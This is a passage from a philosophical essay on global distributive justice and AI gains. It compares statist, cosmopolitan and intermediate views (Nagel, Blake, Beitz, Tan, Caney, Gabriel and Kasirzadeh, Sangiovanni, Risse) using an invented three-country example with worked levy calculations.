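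Blake and Nagel also disagree about what states owe beyond their borders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Blake among the moderates, who think that justice also requires states to help one another become and remain decently governed. Nagel is at the extreme end because he recognises no duties of distributive justice outside the state. Blake could probably accept something like the $30bn a year for C's courts, schools and clinics, but it would matter to Nagel how much of that money relieves severe need.

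### Borders and the coercion of outsiders

Blake argues that a state does not coerce foreigners and so does not owe them equality. Abizadeh (2007) replies in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* that states plainly do coerce foreigners, because they use force every day to keep them out. Blake had anticipated this objection and answered that each form of coercion needs its own justification, and that turning someone away is different from ruling over a member.

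Abizadeh then considers three differences between domestic and border coercion that might justify limiting claims to equality to fellow citizens. The first is that only domestic coercion deeply affects people's lives. But many migrants sell everything they own and risk death at a border because so much depends on which side they live on. The second is that a state coerces its citizens through law, while it deals with foreigners largely at the government's discretion. Abizadeh accepts this as roughly true but finds the inference perverse, since the state would owe foreigners less because it treated them lawlessly. The third is that domestic law sets the terms of production and exchange, but border controls also do this by deciding who may work where.

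Abizadeh thinks Nagel's version is perverse in the same way. If justice applies only when a ruler acts in his subjects' name, a ruler can escape its demands by dropping the pretence. Nagel answers this in his discussion of colonial rule by reading "in their name" broadly. A colonial government that claims political authority expects its subjects to uphold its laws and professes to serve their interests, so justice applies to it. One could add that real tyrants nearly always demand loyalty as well as obedience. This answer covers most rulers in history, but not the imaginary tyrant in Walton's paper, who rules by armed force and claims no right to do so. His subjects starve while he builds monuments to himself, and it would be very odd to deny that the distribution of food there is a matter of justice.

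Miklosi challenges the claim that governments merely force foreigners to stay out. Governments also claim a right to control their borders, expect outsiders to respect it, and rely on all other states to recognise it. Miklosi concludes that the border system as a whole requires everyone to obey, so everyone can demand a justification of its overall effects.

The statist can still reasonably reply that different kinds of coercion may call for different responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with three examples of government coercion: making citizens buy health insurance, stopping a foreigner at the border and secretly overthrowing an unfriendly regime. A owes the migrant a justification, but it might be able to meet her complaint either by letting her in or by helping to ensure that she can live decently at home. Niño Arnaiz, in *States Without Borders*, takes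 the first route, keeping the state as the main site of justice while denying that this gives it a right to exclude people. Open borders would greatly benefit people who moved from C to A but do much less for those who stayed in C, so the choice between these answers affects who benefits.

### Trade rules that countries cannot refuse

Cohen and Sabel (2006) also challenge the fifth premise, in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?"). They argue that a country cannot in practice refuse the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), because it would lose access to markets it depends on. This means, in their view, that the WTO in effect makes rules for the citizens themselves. A statist might tell citizens who dislike the rules to complain to their own government for accepting them, but Cohen and Sabel find this answer almost facetious, because everyone knows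 the government had no real choice.

Walton supports them by separating three things that Nagel could mean by authority:

- It could be power that the people have authorised. But then justice would not apply inside a dictatorship.
- It could be a claimed right to rule. But then it would not apply under the tyrant who claims nothing, and it might apply to United Nations bodies that do claim such a right.
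- It could be the power to impose rules that people cannot refuse at a reasonable cost. This covers the tyrant, but Walton argues that it also covers the WTO.

The third meaning does not require that refusal be impossible. David Hume gave the example of a man who wakes up on a ship and is free to leave it only by jumping into the sea. Most citizens are free to emigrate in about the same sense. A country that left the WTO would lose its right to non-discriminatory treatment in other members' markets, and Walton noted in 2009 that no state had tried to leave. He also cited the hardship of non-members such as North Korea and Turkmenistan, but this is weaker evidence because both countries had many other reasons to be poor.

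For example, suppose trade rules require C to enforce patents on A's AI models, and C's police arrest a local programmer for copying one. The police act for C, but C could not reject the rule without serious harm to itself, and the profits go to A. In *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, Valentini calls this kind of situation systemic coercion, which people suffer through rules that enough agents uphold together. She distinguishes it from interactional coercion, in which one agent coerces another. She argues that both need justification and that systemic coercion across borders calls for worldwide principles of socio-economic justice.

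Risse replies that a state's coercion is much more immediate and pervasive, and that even international law relies on states to enforce it. The point about enforcement does not help the programmer, who is in prison either way. The point about pervasiveness is better, because the WTO does not tax people, educate them or police their streets, so its members share far less than fellow citizens do. But this suggests that trade rules create narrower claims, or that a weaker standard than equality applies to them, not that they create no claims of justice at all.

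### Whether equality depends on coercion at all

Caney, in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, rejects Blake's starting point and argues that egalitarian principles apply worldwide whether or not a coercive state exists. Abizadeh identifies a logical gap in Blake's argument that helps Caney's case. Blake argues that coercion is enough to create a claim to equality, but it follows that foreigners have no such claim only if nothing else can create one. Similarly, a broken contract gives someone a right to compensation, but so does a car accident. *A Brief for Pluralism*, an unsigned manuscript, points out that one can accept coercion as a source of distributive duties without treating it as the only one.

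Blake could answer that nobody has found another convincing source of claims to equality. That depends on how well the arguments from cooperation and common humanity fare, but his view faces a problem either way. Suppose the citizens of A became so law-abiding that they paid their taxes and respected property without police. A's poor would surely not lose their claim to a fair share as a result. Nagel can handle this case a little better, since the laws would still apply in everyone's name, but his argument also requires coercion.

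Miklosi poses a dilemma for Nagel about whether undeserved inequality is bad in itself. If it is not, people have no reason to complain about sharing responsibility for it. If it is, people who produce it together through world trade have some reason to build institutions that would reduce it, even if nobody is to blame so far.

Nagel has a way out of the dilemma that Miklosi thinks looks fatal. On Walton's reading, Nagel objects to unequal treatment by an authority that demands obedience, not to inequality as such. A teacher who marks one child more generously than another does something wrong, while a stranger who gives a present to only one of them does not. This reply also clears up a possible confusion in the argument, raised in Pomona College's course notes *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018). The notes distinguish the idea that people who uphold the rules must reduce inequality from the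 idea that people who have to obey the rules may complain about it. If the wrong is unequal treatment, the argument rests on the second idea. But then premise three, about shared responsibility, adds little, and it is harder to explain why people who have to obey another country's rules may not complain too.

### An incentive to keep world institutions weak

If only a common authority can create claims to equality, a rich country has a reason not to create one. Suppose a world authority would give everyone an equal claim to the $1,000bn of AI gains in the example, so that each country would receive about $333bn. C would gain $313bn a year, B would gain $153bn and A would lose $467bn. On Nagel's view, A could avoid this loss, without injustice to C, by preventing the authority from being created.

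An incentive to avoid a duty does not prove that the duty doesn't exist. People who choose not to have children also avoid the duties of parents, and they wrong nobody. But A's position is different because it already affects C through trade and shared risk. Nagel expects effective world institutions to arise first because they serve powerful states, and demands for legitimacy to follow. He may be right about the order, but C's people would have to wait a long time for legitimate institutions.

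Mráz (2010), in *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, argues that on Nagel's own premises, states may not remain separate. Nagel accepts that people without a government have a duty to set one up, because they cannot otherwise secure one another's basic rights. Mráz thinks the same reasons support a global authority, to which Nagel's egalitarian duties would then apply. Nagel could reply that separate states can secure basic rights well enough. AI may weaken that reply, because separate states fail to secure those rights if C's government cannot protect its people from a dangerous system that a company trains in A.

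### What A would owe C

Suppose 10 million people in C lack enough food and basic medicine, and meeting these needs would cost $5bn a year. Nagel's humanitarian duty covers this sum. If A's AI gains doubled to $1,600bn, A could pay the $5bn more easily but would owe C nothing more, because C's people have no claim to the gains as such.

Suppose A's poorest tenth earn $20,000 a year, ten times the average income in C. Under this argument, they can demand that A's laws share out the gains from AI in a way that treats them as equals. C's poor can make a similar demand about their own country's AI income, but that is only $20bn.

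The view is more demanding about risk. If everyone has a right not to be killed or injured, A cannot excuse recklessness with dangerous systems by saying that it shares no state with the victims. A statist can therefore insist that A make its AI safe and still deny C any share of the profits. Nagel's argument does not settle who should pay the $60bn for the joint safety programme. The countries may bargain over the split, as long as C's contribution does not push its people into severe need.

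### Rules that bind foreign users

Suppose A orders its AI companies to check every user's identity, refuse certain requests and report suspicious ones to A's police. Clinics in C use these companies' models, so the law changes what a doctor in C can do. But A threatens only the companies. If the doctor refuses to identify herself, she loses the service but isn't arrested. If coercion means force or the threat of force against a particular person, A coerces its own companies but only sets conditions on the doctor's use of their models. An export ban would look more like border enforcement, because A would use force to stop a willing seller from selling to a willing buyer.

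On Walton's broader test, the answer depends on the doctor's alternatives. If her clinic could switch to B's models within a month, she can refuse A's terms. But if the clinic would have to close without A's models, she has about as little choice as Hume's passenger.

Nagel would also ask in whose name A acts. A's parliament represents A's citizens, and it can order companies to block requests without asking the doctor to accept anything. If it declared that users everywhere had a duty to follow its rules for the common good, it would be claiming authority over the doctor and would owe her a justification. A careful government would avoid owing her one by leaving out the declaration. That would make the doctor no better off, so Abizadeh's charge of perversity seems right here.

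Even if A coerces her, she may not be able to claim much. Blake connects equality with the laws that structure a person's whole economic life, and C still makes most of those laws. She could fairly demand that A's rules treat C's clinics no worse than A's own, but she would need a further argument to claim part of the $800bn.

### A world body that can halt training

Suppose a treaty creates a body that licenses frontier training and can halt it anywhere. If the body had a fixed decision procedure, as the panel of regulators does, and the power to enforce its decisions, it would be the kind of collective agent that Miklosi's version of Nagel's argument requires.

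Most of the people the body coerced would be in A and B, because all the frontier computing is there. If the claim to a justification depends on coercion, A's AI companies would have the most obvious complaint and C's farmers would have hardly any. But people in C would also be subject to the body's coercive rules, even if no one had yet had to enforce them there. If engineers in C raised the money for a large data centre, the body could refuse them a licence and stop them by force.

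It is less clear in whose name the body would act. If it acted only for the governments that signed the treaty, Nagel could describe it as another bargain between states. If it claimed to act for humanity and expected people to obey decisions they thought mistaken, it would be asking of them what a state asks of its citizens. It might well need to make this larger claim, because engineers in A are unlikely to abandon a profitable training run out of respect for a treaty that their own government has come to regret.

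The licensing body would still have a narrower role than a state. AI gains are less than 8% of the three countries' total income, so it would resemble the regulator of one large industry. But its decisions would move money between countries. Suppose it licenses only two companies, both in A, and A's yearly AI gains rise by $50bn because the companies face no new competitors. C's people could ask why they should accept a rule that protects those profits. A levy on the licences, paid into a common fund, might be part of an answer. C's people would have a much larger claim if AI came to produce most of the world's income, because the body would then control the terms on which almost everyone made a living.

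A and B could get much the same result through a private agreement about which companies may train frontier models. C would face the same closed market, and A might earn the same extra $50bn. Nagel's conditions would no longer hold, because there would be no central authority and nobody would claim to act for humanity. It is hard to see why C's people should lose their claim to a share of that money simply because A and B chose not to sign a treaty.

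## Domestic standards applied to the whole world

Cosmopolitans have proposed two arguments that would give C's people a claim on A's AI gains even without a shared authority. One is that the world economy ties people together much as a national economy does. The other is that nobody chooses where to be born, so nobody should be much poorer because of it. Either argument could support far larger payments than Rawls's duty of assistance. Under one version of a worldwide difference principle, C would receive $245bn a year, with no end date, instead of $30bn a year for ten years.

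### Extending the original position to everyone

The political theorist Charles Beitz took the route through the world economy in 1979, and Pogge followed in 1989. Both accepted Rawls's method and disputed only his decision to stop at the border. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Principles of justice apply to a society's "basic structure", the major institutions that set the terms of cooperation and divide its advantages.
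2. International institutions and trade rules do the same thing across borders.
3. The people they connect therefore belong to a single scheme of cooperation.
4. Whoever chooses principles for that scheme must not know anyone's nationality, just as Rawls's representatives do not know anyone's class.
5. They would choose the difference principle for the world, for the same reasons that Rawls's representatives choose it for one country.

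The representatives here speak for individuals, not for whole peoples as in *The Law of Peoples*. One of them might turn out to represent a farmer in C, and good government in C would not make up for a bad outcome for that farmer.

The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1982 that trade is the wrong kind of relationship because it does not make peoples partners in one enterprise. The Beaker Folk of prehistoric Europe exchanged pots and weapons with other peoples, and nobody thinks this made them partners. On Barry's view, if a clinic in C buys access to a model from A at an agreed price, neither side owes the other anything more.

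Tan (2006), in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*, points out that modern trade rests on international rules about who owns what, including patents and each state's ownership of the resources in its territory. These rules determine what each side has to sell before any trade begins. The philosopher Samuel Freeman replies that the rules derive from national laws and treaties between independent peoples. Tan answers that a rule can come to bind parties that never agreed to it, as human rights law did with states that had never signed the treaties.

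Tan's answer deals with Barry's example, since it identifies shared rules that somebody has to justify. It gives less support to step five, because the difference principle ranks whole economic systems, including their taxes, schools and property laws, and the international rules cover only part of such a system.

The argument also gives the weakest claims to people with the fewest economic ties, who are often the poorest. Tan imagines two communities on the same river. The one upstream stretches a net across it, so the one downstream has to work longer hours to catch enough to live on. Tan thinks the people downstream are owed an explanation, whereas Nagel would require one only if the net threatened their subsistence. A cheap AI service that takes work from C's translators is like the net. However, Tan concedes that outsiders have little reason to complain if a policy gives them a worse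 deal than insiders without making them worse off than before. If most of A's $800bn comes from new drugs and software that take nothing away from C, the river example gives C no claim to that money.

Miller, a critic of the cosmopolitan view, observed in 2005 that Beitz and Pogge had both moved to less contentious premises. Beitz now stressed the harmful effects of inequality, and Pogge stressed human rights violations. As far as Miller knew, neither had given up his earlier view.

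### The luck of birthplace

In *Luck, institutions, and global distributive justice*, Tan (2011) defends luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should have poorer prospects because of bad luck. This view accepts inequalities that result from people's own choices and effort. Tan contrasts it with "democratic equality", which limits the gap between rich and poor citizens because a democracy needs fair terms of cooperation among equals. That reason applies only where there is a democracy to protect. Luck egalitarianism applies wherever luck shapes people's lives, including across borders, because citizenship is a matter of luck and affects nearly every part of a person's life.

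Caney thinks equality matters because everyone should have a fair chance to pursue their own goals, of which taking part in politics is only one. His principle of global equality of opportunity requires that people of equal ability and motivation have equal chances, wherever they are born. Suppose two girls are equally good at mathematics and equally determined to become engineers, but one is born in A and the other in C, where the average income is a fortieth of A's. Almost everyone would call the second girl's poorer chances unjust if they were due to caste, and Caney sees no reason to judge a difference of country more leniently.

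Caney also challenges the assumption that A's gains belong to A. A government that has taken out a loan cannot share all its money among its citizens, because it owes some of that money to the lender. Similarly, we cannot say how A should divide $800bn among its citizens until we know whether foreigners have a claim to some of it.

The comparison with caste proves less than it seems to, because an unearned fact can still matter morally. Nobody earns a disability, for example, yet it can entitle a person to extra help. A statist can therefore agree that being born in A is pure luck and still hold that it places someone in a relationship that carries special duties. The comparison does show that A's people do not deserve their head start, so they need some other reason for keeping everything they gain from it.

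Critics say that luck egalitarianism has absurd results even within one country. It seems to deny help to people who ruin themselves through bad choices, and to require public money for cosmetic surgery for unattractive people. Tan replies that the principle governs only how people divide what a shared economy produces, which leaves room for other moral duties, such as a duty to rescue the reckless.

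National choices are a harder problem. Suppose B's voters choose shorter working hours, and B's children end up with fewer opportunities than A's. The children did not choose this, so it is bad luck for them, and global equality of opportunity would require A to compensate them or B to change its law. Miller (2005) concludes in *Against Global Egalitarianism* that systematically pursuing such equality would leave no room for national self-determination.

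Miller also asks how we could tell whether opportunities are equal. The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf had described a world in which a child from rural Mozambique is as likely as a Swiss banker's child to reach the banker's position. Taken literally, Miller says, this would require unlimited migration, and the Mozambican child would still be less fluent in German. It makes more sense to ask for equivalent opportunities, such as running a bank in Mozambique for the same pay, but then we need a way to compare different things. We call two villages equal if one has a football pitch and the other a tennis court, but not if one has a school and the other a church. Miller thinks we can make these judgments because we share a culture, and that the world as a whole has no common understanding that would let us judge, for example, whether Icelanders, with better schools, are better off than the Portuguese,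 with better beaches.

He concedes that we may not need an answer to see that a typical citizen of Niger has fewer opportunities than any European, since everyone values survival and literacy. The objection therefore shows that exact equality is impossible to define, which is a problem when comparing A with B, but it casts little doubt on the gap between A and C.

A final test for the luck view is whether inequality is unjust even between people who have nothing to do with each other. If explorers found Atlantis, an island whose people had never affected anyone else and were twice as rich as we are, it would be strange to conclude that we had been victims of injustice all along. A luck egalitarian can accept that conclusion. Tan avoids it because he thinks a natural fact such as birthplace becomes a matter of justice only when institutions turn it into a disadvantage, but this makes his argument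 from luck depend on shared institutions after all. The Atlantis case is a stronger objection to the theory than to C's claim, since C trades with A, follows the same patent rules and bears the risks of A's technology.

### What a worldwide difference principle would require

Suppose an international levy takes a share *t* of A's and B's AI gains and pays the proceeds to C's people. Those gains are $980bn before the levy. Companies invest less when they keep less, so assume that the levy shrinks the gains to 980(1 − *t*). A 10% levy, for instance, would reduce them to $882bn and then take a tenth of that. In billions of dollars, the revenue is

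980*t*(1 − *t*).

This is zero at a rate of 0%, because the levy takes nothing, and at 100%, because there is nothing left to tax. Its slope is 980(1 − 2*t*), which is zero at *t* = 1/2, so a 50% levy raises the most. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars, and the last column includes the $20bn that C already gains from AI.

| Levy | C receives | A keeps | B keeps | Total AI gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
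| 0% | 0 | 800 | 180 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 184 | 450 | 101 | 755 |
| 50% | 245 | 200 | 45 | 510 |
| 75% | 184 | 50 | 11 | 265 |

Under the difference principle, the levy should be 50%, because no other rate gives C more. Someone who cared only about the gap between A and C might prefer 75%, which would narrow it by about another $900 per head but leave C's people about $600 poorer than at 50%.

The 50% levy destroys $490bn of gains to give C $245bn, but an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A common way to allow for this is to add up the logarithms of incomes, so that a given percentage change counts equally at every income level. Including AI gains, average income falls from $88,000 to $82,000 in A and from $41,800 to $40,450 in B, and rises from $2,200 to $4,650 in C. The natural logarithms change by −0.071, −0.033 and +0.748, so their sum rises by about 0.645. By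 this measure the levy is a large improvement, even though almost half of the world's AI gains disappear.

The same measure also points to a weakness in the difference principle. The sum of the logarithms is highest at a levy of about 46%. Lowering the levy from 50% to 46% would cost each person in C about $16 a year and let A and B keep another $41bn between them. The principle rules out this change because it gives the worst-off complete priority, no matter how small their loss or how large everyone else's gain.

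These results depend on how strongly companies respond. If gains shrank twice as fast, the best rate would be 25% and C would receive $122.5bn. If they did not shrink at all, the principle would require taking the entire $980bn, and C's people would still be the poorest, with $12,000 each.

A more basic problem is that the principle properly applies to all income, and AI gains are only a small part of it. If other income responded to a levy in the same way, a levy of about 1.9% on everything A and B earn would also raise $245bn. It would destroy only about $250bn, because a low rate on a large base does less damage than a high rate on a small one. The principle would then justify a higher rate, since C would still be far behind. A cosmopolitan who could tax all income would therefore have no reason to single out AI for a 50% levy. Such a levy makes sense only if taxing other income is politically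 impossible.

The principle compares people, not countries, so it also covers the poor in A. But A's poorest tenth, with $20,000 each, are not the worst-off group in the world, so they have lower priority than C's poor.

### Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's case for sharing technology

People have reasons to share technology that do not depend on Rawls. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with the Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. After a Flemish surgeon published a similar device in 1723, it became standard within a decade. Volvo, by contrast, let every carmaker use its 1959 three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

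Their "Central Claim" is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. It covers technologies that could transform many areas of life and create enormous value, so it might not cover AI if AI turned out not to meet that description. Under the claim, inventors may receive more than others, but no one may have an exclusive right to the benefits. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose products the claim would cover.

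One argument for applying domestic standards to the whole world is that every invention draws on a shared stock of knowledge. Four others concern human rights, beneficence, the circumstances of birth and the global economy.

The argument from **human rights** starts from the Universal Declaration of 1948, which includes a right to share in the benefits of science. People can claim a technology if they need it to secure basic goods such as health and education, or if it is the best feasible way to provide them. The duty falls first on their own state and, if it fails, on others able to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this claim ends once basic needs are met, although better technology may raise the standard of what counts as a basic need. They also concede that most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary for human rights.

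**Beneficence**, the duty to do good, applies whether or not the people who benefit are in desperate need. If someone can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it. Proponents of this argument concede that advanced AI is very expensive to build, but reply that we should judge the cost against the good it does. But much of the principle's appeal was that it required only a small sacrifice. The 50% levy would leave A $600bn worse off, and few people would call that a small sacrifice, however much good it did. Beneficence is a much stronger reason to let more people use a model that already exists, if each additional user costs little.

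The argument from the **circumstances of birth** is a form of luck egalitarianism. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. The argument applies to everyone and to every advanced technology for as long as unchosen inequality lasts, and it does not depend on what caused that inequality. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that many people who find the lottery of birth unfair deny that this unfairness alone gives anyone a duty to correct it. They say defenders may simply have to insist that it does, but add that justice can have other sources.

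One of those sources is the **global economy**, in which people cooperate under enforced rules they cannot escape. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that this economy is unjust even by undemanding standards, since 650 million people go hungry, and that those with the power to help must do so. Their argument covers everyone the world economy affects. Because it aims to remedy injustice, it would presumably no longer apply if the economy became just, although a just economy might spread AI's gains anyway. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that theorists disagree about how demanding global justice is, and that the main duty may fall on wealthy states rather than on those who develop the technology.

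Having several arguments makes the Central Claim harder to reject, since someone who doubts one may accept another. But the arguments jointly support only the conclusion that everyone should receive something significant, and they could justify very different amounts. C's people already gain $200 each from AI. If their basic needs were met, they would be owed nothing more under the argument from human rights, but A's $8,000 would still be objectionable under the argument from birth.

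### Why not simply share money?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give several reasons for focusing on technology, even though A could also try to make people's prospects fairer by sending cash and letting C decide what to buy. Electricity and the internet shaped people's opportunities for decades, and AI may do the same. Aid often comes with conditions, while mobile phones have improved incomes, education and public health in poor countries without many of the usual difficulties of aid. They also argue that governments are not transferring money on the scale required, so the responsibility may pass to those who control the technology.

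The last reason concerns what donors are willing to do, and a government that refuses to send money may also refuse to share its best models. The other reasons depend on circumstances. Suppose A spends $2bn a year running AI services for C's clinics. If the services are worth $10bn to C, they are much better than a $2bn cheque. If half the clinics have no electricity and the services are worth only $1bn, C would be better off with the cheque.

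Money may not replace access to technology. Adam Smith observed that people in eighteenth-century Britain needed a linen shirt and leather shoes to appear in public without shame. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that access to technology may play a similar part today. If employers and courts came to expect everyone to use an AI assistant, a small cash payment would not remove the disadvantage of lacking one.

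They do not insist on sharing the technology itself, however. A person can benefit materially from AI through a share of the profits. This answers much of the objection, but it also makes AI less special, because if cash will do, it is hard to see why C should care whether it comes from AI or from oil.

### Capabilities and a worldwide threshold

A standard can apply to everyone in the world without requiring equality. The capabilities approach, developed by Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, focuses on what people are able to do and be, because the same resources do more for some people than for others. For example, a medical chatbot that is useful to a nurse with a good internet connection is of little use to a patient who cannot read. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and argues that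 justice requires everyone to reach a threshold level of each.

Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, apply her list to AI. They argue that the industry puts "downward pressure" on the capabilities of people who may already be near or below the threshold. Much of their evidence concerns how companies make AI:

- Tin mining on the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung has damaged farms, forests and fish stocks. Nvidia reports that some of its suppliers are there.
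- A *Time* investigation in 2023 found that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexually abusive material to make ChatGPT safer.
- Tests of ChatGPT in 2023 found more errors in languages with little online text, such as Javanese. These tests are too old to tell us much about current models.

Downward pressure can occur without a net loss. For example, mining may harm health in one district while AI diagnosis improves it in the rest of the country. Sahebi and Formosa accept that AI will help some vulnerable people, and they do not try to show that it does more harm than other industries. They also admit that it is hard to say where the thresholds lie in different places. Still, their approach has an advantage over adding up incomes because it gives each person a claim to reach the threshold. Cheaper diagnoses for others therefore do not make up for a miner's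 ruined health.

Keeping the ten items separate also avoids Miller's worry about equality of opportunity, that it requires combining schools and beaches into one score. Some cultural disagreement remains. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin criticised the list as too Western, and Sen thinks people should work out such lists through public discussion in each context.

Suppose it would take $90bn a year to bring everyone in C up to the threshold. On the earlier assumption about how companies respond, a levy of about 10% on A's and B's AI gains would raise that amount, and the world would lose about $100bn of those gains instead of $490bn. If A's gains later doubled, C would be owed nothing more as long as its people stayed above the threshold. The $90bn figure is invented. Calculating the real one would require first settling where the thresholds are.

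The approach requires more than the levy. Nussbaum also holds multinational companies responsible for promoting capabilities in the regions where they operate. Sahebi and Formosa therefore propose international standards for the pay, safety and mental health care of data workers, and a check on how an AI system would affect people's capabilities before anyone deploys it in areas such as health or education. Under these standards, an AI company in A that had paid the levy in full could still owe its Kenyan contractors better conditions.

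*Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) draws on Rawls and the capabilities approach to propose four tests of whether AI arrangements are fair to poorer countries: who receives the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries are building their own capacity. A payment of $90bn could bring all of C's people above the threshold today and still fail the last two tests if C had no say in the rules and no engineers who could run the systems its clinics depend on.

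## Standards for institutions that states share

On Nagel's view, C's people have no claim of distributive justice on A, while on the cosmopolitan view they have the same kind of claim as A's own citizens. Several philosophers reject both positions and think trade bodies, regional unions and similar institutions create duties of justice, but weaker ones than a state creates, because these institutions control less of people's lives. On this third view, C's claims on A would depend on which institutions the two states share and what those institutions do.

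A body that tests AI models is a useful case for comparing these views. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a small example, a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that British and American government institutes published in July 2026. On 41 tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, while the best American models did so on about 20. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A hospital or bank in any country could use this information, even if its government took no part in the testing.

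Suppose A, B and C set up a joint body of this kind. It tests every frontier model before release, and all three countries forbid their clinics, banks and power companies to use a model that has not passed. Its reports describe each model's weaknesses, and acting on the reports prevents losses of $30bn a year. C has no frontier models to submit, but it supplies testers who work in its languages and accident reports from its clinics. In return it might ask for a vote, the full reports, or a share of the $1,000bn of AI gains.

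### A fair return for sustaining a collective good

The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni thinks claims to equality arise from reciprocity, which means giving people a fair return for what they have given you. Heaney (2016) sets out his argument in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*. People need certain collective goods to form and follow a plan of life, chiefly physical security and a stable system of law and property. Fellow citizens provide these for one another by obeying the law and paying taxes. A successful citizen therefore owes part of her success to people who did less well, and Sangiovanni argues that a fair return to them must be egalitarian.

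The contributions need not be large or equal. Sangiovanni considers a minimal state that provides only courts, police and an army. The rich can keep their wealth there only because the poor respect property and pay their taxes, so the rich do not make a fair return just by continuing to fund the police. Disabled citizens who obey the law and pay taxes have the same claim to equality as anyone else, even if inaccessible buildings and inflexible working hours keep them out of many jobs. Because the argument does not depend on coercion, A's poor would keep their claims even if A had no police and people still obeyed the law.

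Sangiovanni thinks these duties become weaker as institutions become looser. The European Union creates some distributive duties, but weaker ones than a state does. The global order could not sustain a market or a legal system by itself, because it relies on states for money and administration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, an international system creates distributive claims only to the public goods it produces. The testing body prevents $30bn of losses, so even an equal split would give each country only $10bn, compared with $333bn from an equal split of all AI gains.

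In practice it may be hard to say what the body has produced. Suppose buyers trust A's models only because the models have passed the body's tests, and A's companies would earn $40bn less without its approval. C's testers helped to create that trust, so by Sangiovanni's reasoning C has some claim to the $40bn as well.

Heaney accepts Sangiovanni's principle but disputes his facts. He argues that cross-border ownership of capital and some kinds of trade also involve the relevant kind of reciprocity. For example, if investors in A own a data centre in C, their property is safe only because C's people respect it, much as the poor protect the property of the rich in the minimal state. This may give C's people a claim on the data centre's profits. It is a weaker reason to share what the same investors earn in A, where other people sustain the law. Heaney describes the relationships he has found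 as fairly narrow.

### Rules that people cannot avoid

Cohen and Sabel objected to Nagel that countries cannot in practice refuse world trade rules. They think such rules create a duty of inclusion, which requires those who make the rules to give some weight to the interests of everyone the rules bind. Citizens can demand more from their own government, which must treat them as equals.

Inclusion does not settle how much weight the body should give each state's people. Suppose testing a medical model in C's main language would cost $50m and prevent $200m of harm to C's patients. The body would run the test if it counted that harm at half its value ($100m), but not if it counted it at a tenth ($20m). Both policies satisfy inclusion because they give C's patients some weight, so choosing between them requires a further standard.

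Moellendorf holds that an association creates duties of social justice if it is relatively strong and largely non-voluntary, supplies a significant part of the background rules of people's public lives, and has norms that people can change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks both states and the world economy meet these conditions. Fellow citizens owe one another "inclusive and equal citizenship", while participants in the world economy owe one another a less demanding form of reciprocity.

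The testing body is non-voluntary if leaving it would deprive C's clinics of all good models. But it probably does not supply enough of the background rules, because it governs only one kind of product. That could change if schools, courts and employers came to depend on approved models. Moellendorf's conditions are together sufficient for duties of justice, so a body that fails one of them might still create such duties for another reason.

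Valentini argues that principles of justice serve to make coercion compatible with everyone's freedom, so interactional coercion by one agent and systemic coercion through shared rules need different principles. If the body threatens to suspend C for hiring an outside expert, the coercion is interactional, and C needs rules that limit what the body may do. Coercion is systemic when every government, insurer and software seller insists on approved models, and that arrangement must meet standards of socio-economic justice. She is concerned with relative as well as absolute poverty, because people with far more resources than others can shape those others' opportunities.

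### Several grounds, each with its own principle

Risse (2012), in *A Précis of On Global Justice*, argues that it is a mistake to look for a single ground of justice. He gives each of his five grounds a separate principle:

| Ground | What justice requires |
|---|---|
| Membership in a state | Equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle |
| Common humanity | Everyone has enough to lead a distinctively human life |
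| Collective ownership of the earth | Everyone has the opportunity to meet basic needs from the earth's resources |
| Membership in the global order | Everyone has enough for their human rights as members of that order |
| Subjection to the trading system | No country gains from trade at the expense of people involved in it |

Risse works out what an institution owes by first asking whom its work is aimed at or most directly affects, and which ground those people share. He then adds the principles of any wider group they all belong to. The WTO's work concerns people in the trading system, but they are also human beings, co-owners of the earth and members of the global order. The WTO therefore has some duties even to citizens of non-member countries. By the same reasoning, people in a fourth country that never signed the testing treaty could demand a warning about a dangerous model.

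Risse also ranks the duties of states, and offers the ranking as his considered judgement. A state must first secure a broadly adequate set of liberties for its own citizens, then attend to the human rights of people everywhere, and later apply the difference principle at home. His account of human rights includes a duty to help build institutions, so A would have to do its part in building C's courts and clinics before it used AI gains to raise the incomes of its own poorest tenth above $20,000. This is surprising for a theory that gives the state a special place.

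### Dependence on another state's goodwill

Political philosophers in the republican tradition define freedom as the absence of domination. One agent dominates another by having unchecked power over its choices, even if it never uses that power. In the standard example, a slave with a kind owner may live almost without interference but still depends on the owner's will. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea to AI, quotes Pettit's requirement that there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little difficulty or penalty.

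Republicans who apply their theory to states usually want international institutions to stop states from dominating one another and to make sure that each state can protect its own citizens from domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a smaller group also wants protections for individuals at the regional or global level, because even well-run states struggle to handle problems such as climate change alone.

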